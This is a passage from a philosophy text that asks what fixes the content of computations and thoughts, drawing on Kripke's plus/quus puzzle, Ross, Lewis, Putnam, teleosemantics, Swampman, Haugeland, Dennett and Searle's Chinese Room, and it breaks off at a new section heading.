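An idea of a good example can guide a teacher only because it is an idea of something, so an account of her purposes has to include an account of content. It is easier to see what might settle content in a much simpler machine. An 8-bit adder is a circuit with two rows of eight input wires and one row of eight output wires, each at a high or a low voltage. If high stands for 1 and low for 0, each row spells out a binary numeral between 0 and 255. The circuit adds column by column from the right, as a child does on paper, and carries from each column to the next. But it has no ninth output wire, so it discards any carry from the last column. Written out in full, the sum of 200 and 100 is

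11001000 + 01100100 = 1 00101100.

The leading 1 is worth 256. Without it the output is 00101100, which is 44.

If the circuit is part of a shop till, 44 is a mistake, because 200 pence and 100 pence make 300. If it tracks a turntable that makes a full turn in 256 steps, 44 is right, because moving 200 steps and then 100 more leaves the turntable 44 steps past its starting point. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 256, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 256. In a third reading, used in many computers, patterns that begin with 1 stand for negative numbers, found by subtracting 256 from their usual value. The first input is then −56, and −56 plus 100 is 44.

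| What the circuit does | Ordinary addition, 0 to 255 | Addition modulo 256 | Ordinary addition, −128 to 127 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 100 give 44 | Wrong, since the sum is 300 | Right | Right, since −56 + 100 = 44 |
| 100 and 100 give 200 | Right | Right | Wrong, since the pattern for 200 now stands for −56 |

The mechanical description of the circuit is the same in every column of the table, so we can't tell from it which of these functions the circuit computes or when it goes wrong.

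Robert Cummins, whose analysis of biological functions we have already met, explains in *Interpretational Semantics* what it takes for a machine to add. Numbers are not states of a machine, so a calculator can only relate physical states, such as button presses, to other physical states, such as displays. It adds if we can read these states as numbers in such a way that the displays give the sums. If g is the function from the machine's inputs to its outputs, and I is an interpretation that assigns numbers to both, the condition is

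g(x) = y if and only if +(I(x)) = I(y).

Cummins thinks there is no further fact about whether the machine represents numbers. If someone mislabelled the buttons and crossed the display wires, the machine would still add, but its users would have to work out a new way to read it.

On this account, the circuit adds modulo 256 under one interpretation, and under another it does ordinary addition as long as the sum lies between −128 and 127. Both descriptions are true. The account implies that, under the shopkeeper's interpretation, the circuit doesn't add when the total is over 255, but it doesn't imply that the till has made a mistake. To call this a mistake, we have to mention that somebody meant the circuit to add. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, holds that a system computes only if some of its states represent something, which is why laptops compute and stomachs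 don't. If he is right, we can't explain content by first finding out what a system computes. Whether or not he is right, we still need to know what makes it true that the shopkeeper means ordinary addition.

### Plus and quus

The American philosopher Saul Kripke raised this question in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which presents an argument he found in Wittgenstein's later work. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic then tells you that you should have said 5, because in the past you used "plus" for a function he calls *quus*:

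x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

All your past answers fit quus as well as plus. If you have added larger numbers, the skeptic can replace 57 with a number larger than any you have added. Kripke agrees that it is crazy to suggest you meant quus, but he thinks that if the suggestion is false, some fact about you must make it false.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that the sceptic accepts that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, and questions only whether you meant "plus" to stand for the function that gives sums. He also lets you know everything about your past behaviour and everything that went through your mind. Recalling a general instruction, such as "count the two heaps together", doesn't help, because he can reinterpret "count" in the same way. If you still can't find the fact that made you mean plus, he concludes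 that there was no such fact. The same reasoning applies to what you mean now, and to every other word.

The natural reply is that, even before anyone asked, you were disposed to answer "125" if asked for 68 + 57. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out three difficulties for this reply. First, some numbers are so large that you would die before you finished reading them. You have no disposition to give their sum, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes. A man who always forgets to carry will say that 19 and 19 make 28. If his dispositions fix what he means, he doesn't mean addition and his answer is right, just as 44 is right if the adder works modulo 256. Third, Kripke says that meaning plus determines what you *should* answer, whereas a disposition determines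 only what you would answer.

Simon Blackburn replied to the difficulty about large numbers that ordinary dispositions also cover cases that will never happen. A glass on Earth would break if someone struck it near Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian answered that we can imagine the glass far away without changing it, but that a person who could add such enormous numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. What someone with that brain would do is weak evidence about a person with an ordinary one.

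Boghossian seems to be right about this, but we don't have to rely on imaginary brains, because a mechanical description covers how a system works as well as its output. A circuit that computed Kripke's original quus function would need a part that compared the inputs with 57 and switched the output to 5. An engineer could open the case and check for that part. Each column of the 8-bit adder, by contrast, does the same thing to its two inputs and the incoming carry, and we could extend the circuit by adding more columns of the same kind. So the physical facts distinguish an adder from a machine that quadds in the ordinary range.

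The sceptic can answer that quus differs from plus only for numbers beyond the machine's range, which it has no parts to handle, or that the machine was built to compute quus and is now malfunctioning. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, stresses that gears stick and components melt in any real machine, so saying which program it runs involves an idealisation. Whether an output is a malfunction depends on the program, which is what we are trying to identify. Stabler, in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that the standard account of computing a function can avoid this objection without being circular. It seems possible to describe a melted component, and what the circuit would do without that damage, before deciding what the circuit computes. But this doesn't help with the missing ninth wire, which isn't damage. Nobody can tell from the circuit alone whether the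 engineer left it out to save money or because turntables don't need it.

Jared Warren makes a similar proposal about people. On his view, someone means addition if she reliably gives sums in the great majority of normal situations, when she is not, for example, drunk or exhausted. The encyclopedia objects that she might mean a quus-like function and be answering wrongly in all of them. This seems unfair to Warren, because his theory is that being disposed in this way *is* meaning addition, and the objection assumes that it isn't. The man who never carries is a harder case, since he may be sober and rested. We think he is making a mistake because he learned the word "plus" from people who carry, and would probably accept their correction. These are physical facts in a broad sense, but many of them also involve other people.

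Kripke's own solution, offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, also appeals to other people. It gives up the search for a fact that makes someone mean addition by "plus". On this view, we can still say that a pupil means addition if her answers agree with ours often enough. This describes fairly well when teachers say such things, but it doesn't explain what makes all of us adders rather than quadders.

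### Ross's argument

In *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992), the American philosopher James Ross uses Kripke's example to argue for a different conclusion. He doesn't doubt that we add, so he infers that adding is not a physical process.

1. Formal thinking, such as adding or drawing a valid inference, is determinate, which means that it has one definite form and excludes every form incompatible with it.
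2. No physical process is determinate in this way.
3. So formal thinking is not wholly a physical process.

Ross allows that thought may have a physical medium, as speech does. For the second premise he describes a function that matches addition until some date beyond the expected life of the universe, and then gives answers that are too high by 1. Whatever an adding machine does, its outputs will fit this function as well as addition. Kripke's sceptic would conclude that there is no fact about whether the machine adds. Ross concludes that it doesn't, since anything that really adds must do that and nothing incompatible with it. In his view, the machine adds "the way puppets walk". (John Searle, whose Chinese Room argument reaches a similar conclusion about understanding language, also holds that computation is not intrinsic to a machine's physics.)

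The first premise depends on what validity requires. The teacher's inference about Moby is valid only if no inference of that form leads from truth to falsehood, including the inferences she will never make. Ross argues that if her thinking were indeterminate between a valid form and an invalid one, it wouldn't be valid reasoning. Someone could reply that people also merely simulate adding and inferring. Ross thinks this reply would force us to give up logic and mathematics. He also thinks it refutes itself, because anyone who denies that people add has to grasp what adding is, and that thought must be as determinate as adding itself.

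Peter Dillard objects that Ross has shown only that we can't tell from our evidence which function a machine computes. He thinks an and-gate and an or-gate, two simple circuits, are determinately different. Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, answers that no list of physical properties shows whether a circuit is an and-gate or a faulty gate of another kind. The gates are also a poor example for Dillard because the same circuit can count as either one. If its output is high only when both inputs are high, it is an and-gate when high stands for "true" but an or-gate when high stands for "false".

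Feser also denies that the argument is about evidence. When a geometry teacher says that no drawn circle is perfect, she doesn't mean that there may be a perfect one somewhere that we haven't found. Similarly, he thinks, the physical facts are compatible with both functions, and not just compatible as far as we know. This is a fair account of what Kripke and Ross intend, but it combines claims that we need to keep apart:

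- Nobody could tell from a mechanical description which function a system computes.
- The physical facts do not fix which function it computes.
- There is no fact about which function it computes.

The first claim is about knowledge, and the other two are about what exists. Ross accepts the second and rejects the third, while the sceptic accepts all three. The first doesn't imply the second, as we saw with the face in the photograph and the list of its dots. To show that meaning doesn't supervene on the physical facts, Ross would need two possible situations that are physically identical, with people adding in one and quadding in the other. His two functions don't give us such a pair, and it is hard to believe that one is possible, because the people in both situations would have the same brains, schools and textbooks, and would correct their children in the same way.

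Ross also has to explain how an immaterial thought can be determinate. Kripke considers the suggestion that meaning addition is a primitive state, unlike any sensation or disposition, and calls it desperate because it leaves the state completely mysterious. Feser replies that the sceptic's arguments work only against sensations and mental images, which Ross also regards as bodily. But calling the state immaterial doesn't explain how *any* finite state could cover infinitely many cases, which was the original difficulty. Ross can still insist that we plainly do add, whether or not anyone can explain how. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who agrees that meaning is irreducible may still hold that it supervenes on the physical facts.

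The dispute continues. *A new problem for naturalizing logico-mathematical knowledge?* (2026) argues that physical properties alone cannot make a physical thing objectively follow a logical or mathematical rule.

### David Lewis on natural functions

The philosopher David Lewis (not related to C. S. Lewis) proposed a physical fact, or at least a fact about properties, that could answer both Kripke and Ross. In a 1983 article he defends what he calls the naive solution. On this view, to add is to go on in the same way when the numbers get big, and to quadd is to do something different. You never intended to do different things in different cases, so you meant addition.

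The sceptic will ask what "the same way" means, since someone who consistently quadds is also doing the same thing each time. Lewis answers that some properties are more *natural* than others, whatever anyone thinks about them. Things that share a natural property, such as unit charge, really resemble each other. Neither adding nor quadding is perfectly natural, but quadding is "worse by a disjunction", because its definition needs an "otherwise". On his view, words and thoughts stand for the most natural candidate that fits how people use them, other things being equal.

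According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boghossian sees no obvious notion of naturalness that would cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. This is a gap in Lewis's theory, though the extra part in a quadding circuit suggests how one might begin to fill it. Another objection is that you know at once that 125 fits what you meant, without comparing how natural different functions are. Lewis can reply that his theory concerns what makes it true that you meant addition, not how you know it.

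Naturalness helps less with the 8-bit adder. It gives us a reason to ignore functions that change their behaviour in the distant future, but addition modulo 256 and the addition of negative numbers are both natural functions. If we had only the circuit to go on, addition modulo 256 would fit its behaviour best, and we would have to say that the circuit never overflows by mistake. We have to look at the till or the turntable to find out whether an overflow is a mistake.

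### The same inside, with different surroundings

Brian Leftow, in reply to Ross, similarly suggests that a person's brain and physical environment may together fix the content of a thought, even if the brain alone doesn't. If so, a thought could still be a physical event, just as a pound coin is made entirely of metal even though the metal alone doesn't determine its value.

The best-known arguments for including the environment come from Hilary Putnam. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975) he imagines a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is not H₂O but a different compound, XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet knows any chemistry. Oscar, on Earth, has a double on Twin Earth who matches him in every internal respect. Suppose that each of them looks at a glass of H₂O and says, "That is water." Putnam holds that Oscar is right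 and his double is wrong, because the double and everyone he learned the word from have always used it for XYZ. The content of their sentences differs, then, although nothing inside the two men does. (Strictly, Oscar's body is mostly H₂O and his double's can't be, but the argument would work equally well with a metal that neither body contains.)

Some philosophers think the two men also share a content, something like "the clear liquid we drink", and that this explains why they both reach for a glass when thirsty. That may be so, but sharing this content doesn't make their sentences true in the same circumstances.

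In another of Putnam's examples, from *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), an ant crawling across sand happens to leave a track that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and isn't trying to draw anything, so Putnam denies that the line depicts him. An artist who had seen photographs of Churchill could have drawn the same line, and it would have been a picture of him. The artist's intention doesn't fully explain this difference, because one must already be able to think of Churchill to intend to draw him. Putnam argues that images and words in the mind don't refer to anything by their own nature, any more than lines in the sand do.

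The same goes for ink that an explosion splashes into the shape of a handyman's letter. If the handyman wrote "My hammer broke" when his hammer was intact, he wrote something false. The ink from the explosion has the same shapes, but it isn't false, because it doesn't refer to any hammer.

These examples count against the view that a physical description of the system alone settles what its content is. A wider physical description would also cover the different molecules in the rivers of the two planets, the light that travelled from Churchill's face to a camera and eventually to the artist's eyes, and the handyman's hammer. So the examples support externalism, but they don't show that content fails to supervene on the physical facts as a whole.

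Feser replies that adding the environment won't help. He uses W. V. Quine's example of a linguist who hears a stranger say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and Feser thinks that facts about the surroundings don't settle which. He also compares a person and the whole physical universe to a large adding machine, and says that nothing in it would show whether the next answer was a sum or a malfunction in a system that was really quadding. This argument takes the same questionable step as before, from the claim that nobody could read the meaning off the physical facts to the claim that those facts leave it open. But it does show that an externalist can't just mention the surroundings and has to say which relation to them matters.

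### Causal theories

Kripke had already suggested one such relation for names, in lectures he gave in 1970. Someone names a whale "Moby", and other people pick up the name from her and pass it on. A speaker at the end of this chain can refer to Moby even if most of what he believes about Moby is false. But Kripke requires each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous one did, and a mechanical description excludes intentions. His account therefore explains how reference spreads but not how it could arise from facts without content.

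A more ambitious theory, that a mental symbol means whatever causes it, has trouble explaining mistakes, because mistakes have causes too. If a child thinks "whale" when she sees a whale, but also when she sees a large shark in murky water, the theory implies that her symbol means "whale or shark in murky water". She would then be right both times, even though she mistook the shark for a whale.

Jerry Fodor's solution is that one of these connections depends on the other. Sharks make the child think "whale" only because whales do. If whales stopped having this effect, sharks would stop too, but if she learned to recognise sharks, whales would still make her think "whale". This seems true of her, but perhaps only because her symbol already means "whale" and she mistakes sharks for whales. If so, Fodor has found a good sign of what she means but hasn't explained what makes her mean it.

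Feser also raises an objection to causal theories that he takes from John Haldane. Every triangle has three sides and every three-sided straight figure is a triangle, so anything that causes thoughts of one is also an example of the other. Yet "triangle" and "trilateral" are different concepts. A causal theorist could reply that the first contains the concept of an angle and the second the concept of a side, and that angles and sides can affect a mind differently. That seems a reasonable answer for complex concepts. It is less clear how a causal theory would account for numbers, since a number such as 57 doesn't cause anything. Causal theories therefore explain the meaning of "whale" better than the meaning of "plus".

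### What a sign is for

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan tries to explain how a sign can be wrong by appealing to selected effects, such as the pumping of a heart. Her theory, set out in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), is a form of *teleosemantics*, which derives a sign's content from the function selection has given it. Just as a damaged heart still has the function of pumping, a sign that fails to match the world still has its content.

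In one of Millikan's examples, a bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the dance varies with the direction and distance of the nectar. Other bees then fly in the corresponding direction. In the past, this response fed the hive when there was nectar in that place, and bees that danced and responded this way left more descendants. For Millikan, the dance therefore means that there is nectar in that place. If someone has removed the nectar since the dancer left it, the dance is false. A sign can be false most of the time. Beavers slap the water with their tails to warn of danger, and the slap means danger although many slaps are false alarms, because an occasional correct warning was enough to keep the habit going.

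In Millikan's theory, a sign's meaning depends on how the animals that *use* it have benefited from it, not on what usually causes it. On a simple causal theory, whatever sets off a false alarm would be part of what the slap means.

In a later paper Millikan applies the theory to Kripke's problem. A male hoverfly sets off to intercept a passing female by turning through an angle that depends on how fast her image moves across his eye. A sceptic could describe a quus-like rule that gives the same turn at every speed any hoverfly has met, but a different turn at some speed that has never occurred. Millikan answers that ancestral males caught females because their turns fitted the ordinary rule, not the quus-like one. This is plausible, but the quus-like rule covers the past cases too, so she needs a reason why only the ordinary rule explains the males' success. The reason seems to be that explanations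 shouldn't include exceptions that explain nothing, which brings her fairly close to Lewis's appeal to naturalness.

Natural selection didn't give the teacher the word "whale". Millikan thinks that it gave us ways of learning, which produce new concepts with functions of their own, and that words survive because both speakers and hearers benefit from using them. "Whale" remains in use partly because it has often directed people's attention to whales. Similarly, the adder's function depends on why people keep making and installing it. In a till, it is there to total prices, so 44 is a mistake. But if one factory makes the same chip for tills and turntables, the chip may have no single function before anyone installs it.

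### The frog

Frogs make it harder to say exactly what selection settles. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described cells in a frog's eye that respond to small dark moving things. The frog snaps at flies, but also at any other small dark thing that moves the right way, such as a lead pellet, and it ignores flies that keep still. It is unclear whether a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

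On Millikan's theory, a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake. Snapping helped earlier frogs when what they caught was food, so the signal in the frog's brain means something like "frog food there". Karen Neander instead bases the signal's content on what the frog's visual system has the function of responding to, which is a small, dark, moving thing. The pellet is such a thing, so on Neander's theory the frog has seen it correctly, even though it isn't food.

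Fodor uses the disagreement against teleosemantics in general. Where frogs evolved, nearly all the small dark moving things were flies, so frogs that snapped at flies and frogs that snapped at small dark moving things would have caught the same number of flies. He argues that selection can't distinguish between these descriptions, so it can't give the signal one content rather than the other. The usual reply is that selection does favour some properties over others that occur with them. If a toy sieve lets only the smallest balls through, and all the smallest balls are green, the balls that reach the bottom are green, but they got through because they are small. Similarly, frogs survived because what they swallowed was nourishing, not because it was dark.

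This reply is right about swallowing, but being small and dark did help explain why the frogs' eyes responded. Millikan and Neander seem to describe different stages of one causal process, and nothing the frog does shows which stage its signal is about. The signal may have no content more precise than "food, of the small dark moving kind". That would be a serious problem in the case of the teacher, who can say "I thought it was a fly, but it's a pellet". A frog can't do anything equivalent, so it isn't clear that a theory of content has to choose. Ross, who thinks that human thought is always definite, would regard this as a sign that teleosemantics explains something less than thought. Its defenders have to show that the things people do and frogs don't, such as correcting themselves and combining concepts, make content as definite as we take ours to be.

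### Swampman

The other standard test is from Donald Davidson's "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, goes to Davidson's house, greets Davidson's friends in what sounds like English and starts typing philosophy articles. Nobody notices a difference.

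Davidson thought that Swampman could not recognise those friends, since he had never met them, and could not mean anything by the word "house", since he had never learned it. Nothing in Swampman has been through selection, so teleosemantics implies that his heart isn't for pumping and that if he typed the three sentences about Moby, they would have no more content than the ink from the explosion.

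Many people find this hard to believe. If someone asked Swampman for 68 + 57, he would say "125", and if he slipped and said "115", he would probably correct himself. Cummins raises a related objection. Theories that explain thinking as computation hold that what a system represents depends on its present structure, so how the system came to exist shouldn't matter. On Cummins's own account, Swampman would be an adder from the first moment, provided we can interpret what he does as adding.

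Millikan accepts that Swampman has no thoughts. She replies that her theory is about what thoughts are, not about everything we might be tempted to call a thought. Similarly, XYZ looks and tastes like water, but if Putnam is right it isn't water, however many people would say it was. The comparison helps her only up to a point. XYZ lacks a certain chemical structure that explains how water behaves. But Swampman's lack of a history doesn't affect anything he does from now on, so it is harder to see why it should determine whether he is thinking.

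The best answer may differ from word to word. "Davidson's wife" seems to need a history, because nothing in Swampman's head links him to her rather than to an exact double on Twin Earth. "Plus" seems to need much less, since Swampman can already add, check and correct himself when he leaves the swamp. Either way, Swampman doesn't undermine the claim that the physical facts fix content. He and Davidson have different physical histories, so if their thoughts differ, a description that went back far enough would include a difference for this to depend on, since Davidson grew up among people and Swampman came from a tree.

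## What machines that follow logic show

Nobody can trace every step by which a teacher's brain gets from two premises about Moby to the conclusion, but we can trace every step a simple enough machine takes. Such a machine might hold a tray of cards, each with either a single letter, such as "P", or two letters with a mark between them, such as "P>Q". Its only rule is to write "Q" when given "P" and "P>Q", and to do the same with any other letters in the same arrangement.

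Suppose someone puts in the cards "P", "P>Q" and "Q>R".

1. A scanner compares the shape on the card "P" with the shape to the left of the ">" on each of the other cards.
2. The shapes match on "P>Q", and this closes a switch.
3. The switch starts a printing arm, which copies the shape to the right of the ">" onto a blank card and drops it into the tray. The tray now also holds "Q".
4. The scanner makes the same comparison with "Q". The shapes match on "Q>R", so the arm prints "R".
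5. No other match would produce a new card, so the machine stops.

These steps depend only on shapes. The machine would work just as well with stars and triangles, and an engineer could describe the scanner, the switch and the arm without knowing whether the cards mean anything.

Suppose that each letter stands for a sentence and that ">" means "if … then". Logicians usually take "if P then Q" to be false only when P is true and Q is false. On this reading, we can prove that the machine never derives a falsehood from truths.

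1. Suppose that X and X>Y are both true, and that the machine therefore prints Y.
2. If Y were false, X>Y would be false too, because X is true.
3. But X>Y is true, so Y is true.

If all the starting cards are true, every card the machine prints must also be true.

The result is different if ">" means "or". Let P be "whales are mammals" and Q be "whales are fish". P is true, and so is "whales are mammals or whales are fish", because one half is true. The machine prints Q, which is false.

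| P | Q | P>Q, read as "if P then Q" | P>Q, read as "P or Q" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True |
| True | False | False | True |
| False | True | True | True |
| False | False | True | False |

The trace of the machine's steps explains why each card appeared, and it is the same whatever ">" means. To explain why we can rely on the cards, we need the proof, which requires someone to say what ">" means first. An engineer who knew only the trace could therefore predict every card without being able to say whether the machine's conclusions followed. But the meaning doesn't affect how the machine runs, since every switch moves the same way if we read ">" as "or". The example also doesn't show that meaning is non-physical, because people's use of the cards may settle what ">" means, if there is an answer to Kripke's sceptic.

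The machine's reliability doesn't determine what ">" means either. The proof uses only the row of the table where P is true and Q is false. A column of four rows can be filled in 2⁴ = 16 ways, and 8 of them have "false" in that row. The column for "P and Q" is one of these, so the machine is just as reliable if ">" means "and".

*Computational Reflections*, a draft book on the foundations of computing, argues that even calling something an instruction goes beyond the mechanical facts. Its example is a computer whose memory has two parts, one for the program and one for the data. Changing either part can change what the computer does, and nothing in the patterns shows which part is the program. Similarly, we could call "P>Q" either a premise or an instruction to print "Q" whenever "P" turns up.

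### A program that looked for proofs

The one-rule machine prints everything it can, but someone who wants to prove a particular theorem has to choose among many permitted steps, most of which lead nowhere. In June 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described the Logic Theorist, a program for finding such proofs, in a RAND Corporation report called *The Logic Theory Machine*. The program relied on *heuristics*, rules of thumb like those people use, rather than on systematic search. Heuristics often work but can fail.

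According to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, the program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, in which Whitehead and Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. It also found a new and better proof of theorem 2.85, which was more than its inventors had expected.

The program could follow logic and still fail 14 times. In *Semantic engines*, Haugeland (1981) divides such machines into a part that generates the permitted steps and a part that chooses among them. Bad choices can make a program miss a proof, but they can't make it prove a falsehood if every permitted step leads from truths to truths.

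The new proof also makes the Logic Theorist a better test than a desk calculator. Newell and Simon gave the program its methods, but they didn't have the proof, so they can't have supplied it. A calculator's answer is easier to credit to its designers, because they could have multiplied 9 by 7 themselves.

### Semantic engines

The American philosopher John Haugeland uses machines like these to solve a puzzle about thinking. People who reason follow rules, but not in the way a falling stone follows the law of gravity, because people find it difficult and often fail. Whether a rule of reasoning applies to a thought also depends on what the thought means. So it seems that something in the head must understand the thoughts and the rules, and apply the rules to the thoughts. This would have to be a little person, or *homunculus*, whose own thinking we would need to explain, perhaps by a further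 homunculus inside it.

Haugeland's solution is that a machine can handle symbols in a way that fits their meaning without responding to that meaning. He defines a *formal system* as a kind of game with definite pieces, positions and permitted moves, unaffected by anything outside the game. Logic and algebra are formal systems, and a computer is a device that plays such games automatically. *Syntax* is the shape and arrangement of symbols, and *semantics* is their meaning. If the starting symbols are true under some interpretation and the rules preserve truth, a machine only has to get the syntax right, and Haugeland says that the semantics "will take care of itself". He borrows Daniel Dennett's term *semantic engine* for such a machine. The one-rule machine is a very small semantic engine if ">" means "if … then", but not if it means "or".

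The one-rule machine doesn't need a homunculus to apply its rule, because the rule is built into the connections between the scanner, the switch and the arm. If the rule were written on one of the cards, something would have to read the card and apply the rule, and that reader's ability to do so would need explaining too. The machine's design explains how unthinking parts can follow a rule of reasoning, but this explanation assumes that the symbols mean something.

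Haugeland discusses which interpretation is right. He imagines a machine that prints strings of arithmetical symbols in an order that looks random. The strings may be in code, with the usual meanings reassigned among the symbols. With 15 symbols, there are over a trillion ways to do this, and he tries two.

| What the machine prints | Read with key A | Read with key B |
|---|---|---|
| =5=1÷ | 9 ÷ 9 = 8 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
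| 71÷92x | 1 = 83 + 7 | 9 = 27 ÷ 3 |
| 84-1x5= | 2 × 6 = 7 ÷ 9 | 8 − 4 = 3 + 1 |

Key A gives falsehoods, while key B gives truths and also lets us make predictions. If the machine has printed "7401", which key B reads as "9 − 6 =", the next symbol should be "x", which stands for three. Keys like this are very rare, so Haugeland thinks someone who finds one has discovered a genuine connection between the symbols and the numbers. That seems right, although the "and" reading of ">" shows that more than one interpretation can pass the test.

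A machine that holds conversations should say things that are true, draw obvious conclusions, fit what is in front of it and answer the question it was asked. Haugeland calls the requirements beyond truth "making sense", and admits that he knows of no satisfactory philosophical account of it.

### Dennett's three stances

Dennett, another American philosopher, asks how we predict what a machine will do. He describes three strategies, which he calls *stances*. Suppose a pawn is attacking a chess program's queen.

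| Stance | What we rely on | What we predict | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | The state of the circuits and the laws of physics | The voltages, and so the move that appears on the screen | We have measured the circuits wrongly |
| Design | What the parts of the program are for | It will score the moves it considers and choose the highest | A component breaks |
| Intentional | What a rational player who wanted to win would do | It will move the queen to safety | The program plays badly |

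The physical stance uses a mechanical description. The design stance goes beyond one because it includes what things are for. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats a chess program as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which saves a great deal of work. Haugeland estimates that an average chess position has 30 to 35 legal moves, so a program that looked five full moves ahead would have to consider about a quadrillion possibilities. Someone who asks what a sensible player would do about the queen can often predict the move at once.

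Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can predict well by taking the intentional stance really is a believer. One objection is that the stance may be only a shortcut for creatures who can't do the physics. In *The intentional stance*, Dennett replies with a story about Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors, and they predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials. But he could have used different words, or asked a colleague to make the call, with the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't notice this, Dennett says, they are missing something "perfectly objective". *Dennett y el realismo fisicista* describes the story as his answer to an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick.

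The Martians are like the physicist who can draw the teacher's marks without knowing English. They could calculate that the market would have reacted in the same way if the broker had used other words, so their failure to see the pattern doesn't show that the physical facts leave it undetermined. They miss it because nothing in physics suggests grouping these different movements together, whereas anyone who knows what it is to order shares does so immediately.

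Philosophers disagree about whether such patterns are real or only useful. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett recalls that critics attacked his comparison of beliefs to centres of gravity, some because centres of gravity are obviously fictions and others because they are obviously real. The Game of Life is a better example for his purposes. In this simulation, each square of a grid turns on or off at every step, depending on its eight neighbours. One arrangement of five lit squares, called a glider, reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. The rules apply only to individual squares, not to gliders, and strictly nothing moves. But if nothing is in the glider's path, we can predict that it will be 100 squares further along the diagonal after 400 steps, without calculating what any square does in between. Anyone could check this prediction, so it is hard to see why we should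 call the glider a fiction.

Some patterns are too easy to find, however. With enough effort, we could read a game of chess into the movements of leaves on a tree. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far Dennett is committed to the reality of his patterns, and proposes a stricter test, under which a physical system has a pattern if a short program can translate the system's states into it. The leaves would fail because their translation would need a separate entry for almost every position. This is a good reason to reject the chess reading, but the test doesn't help with the one-rule machine, since "and" and "if … then" are equally simple translations of ">".

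Dennett's view also seems to imply that a thermostat has beliefs, because we can predict it by saying that it wants the room at 20°C and thinks the room is colder. Jonathan Bennett answers in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that we should talk about beliefs and desires only when this unifies episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. Whenever the thermostat turns on the heating, the same strip bends and closes the same switch, so wants and beliefs add nothing. By contrast, the broker's possible ways of ordering shares have no movement in common. The chess program is harder to classify because it saves its queen by different moves in different positions, but the same scoring routine runs each time.

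### The Chinese Room

The American philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is never enough for understanding, however well the machine behaves. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) uses the example of programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote to answer questions about stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Such a program can answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't mention this.

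Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is in a locked room with a large amount of Chinese writing and some rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to pass out when people pass others in, and he identifies all of them by shape alone. Although he doesn't know it, the symbols coming in are stories and questions, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Yet he doesn't understand a word. His argument is roughly this:

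1. A program consists only of rules for handling symbols by their shapes.
2. Searle could follow any such rules for Chinese without understanding Chinese.
3. So following a program is not enough for understanding.

Searle writes that the symbols have "only a syntax but no semantics". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that his target is functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by their causal role and not by what they are made of.

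According to the *systems reply*, Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be part of him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. He also finds it absurd that adding some bits of paper to a man who doesn't understand Chinese could produce a system that does.

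Searle's answer about memorising isn't conclusive, because a part of something can have a property that the whole lacks. Haugeland notes that one physical object can be several machines at once, as when a computer runs a program that imitates another computer. Asked in English what the Chinese story was about, Searle would say he had no idea, but a question in Chinese would get a correct answer. This is a reason to distinguish the system from Searle, but not much evidence that the system understands. As Searle says, the only ground for thinking it does is that its answers are good, and whether good answers are enough is the point at issue. His further claim that, by the same standard, his stomach would understand things because someone could treat food as information is less convincing, since no short translation would turn digestion into correct answers about a story.

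In the *robot reply*, the computer controls a robot with a camera and limbs, so its symbol for hamburgers is connected in some way to hamburgers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* compares this with causal theories of reference. Searle answers that anyone who gives this reply already concedes that handling symbols is not enough. He also says that the camera would only send more symbols to the man in the room, who wouldn't know where they came from.

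He is right about the concession, and any externalist should be happy to make it. But what the man knows doesn't matter much. On a causal theory, a symbol refers to hamburgers because of its connection with them, whether or not anyone inside the robot is aware of the connection. Likewise, the teacher can think about whales even though the cells in her brain aren't aware of them.

Searle's argument is compatible with mechanism, since he thinks our brains are machines that produce understanding through their physics and chemistry. A program leaves out nearly all of that physics and chemistry, since it could run on water pipes if a man turned the right valves. So even if no program accounts for meaning, a complete mechanical description of a brain might. But Searle doesn't say which of the brain's causal powers matter, and his method of imagining a person who carries out a process without understanding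 seems to count against any candidate. A tiny worker who carried the right chemicals from cell to cell in the teacher's brain wouldn't understand her thoughts, but we don't infer from this that the teacher has no thoughts.

### Borrowed and original meaning

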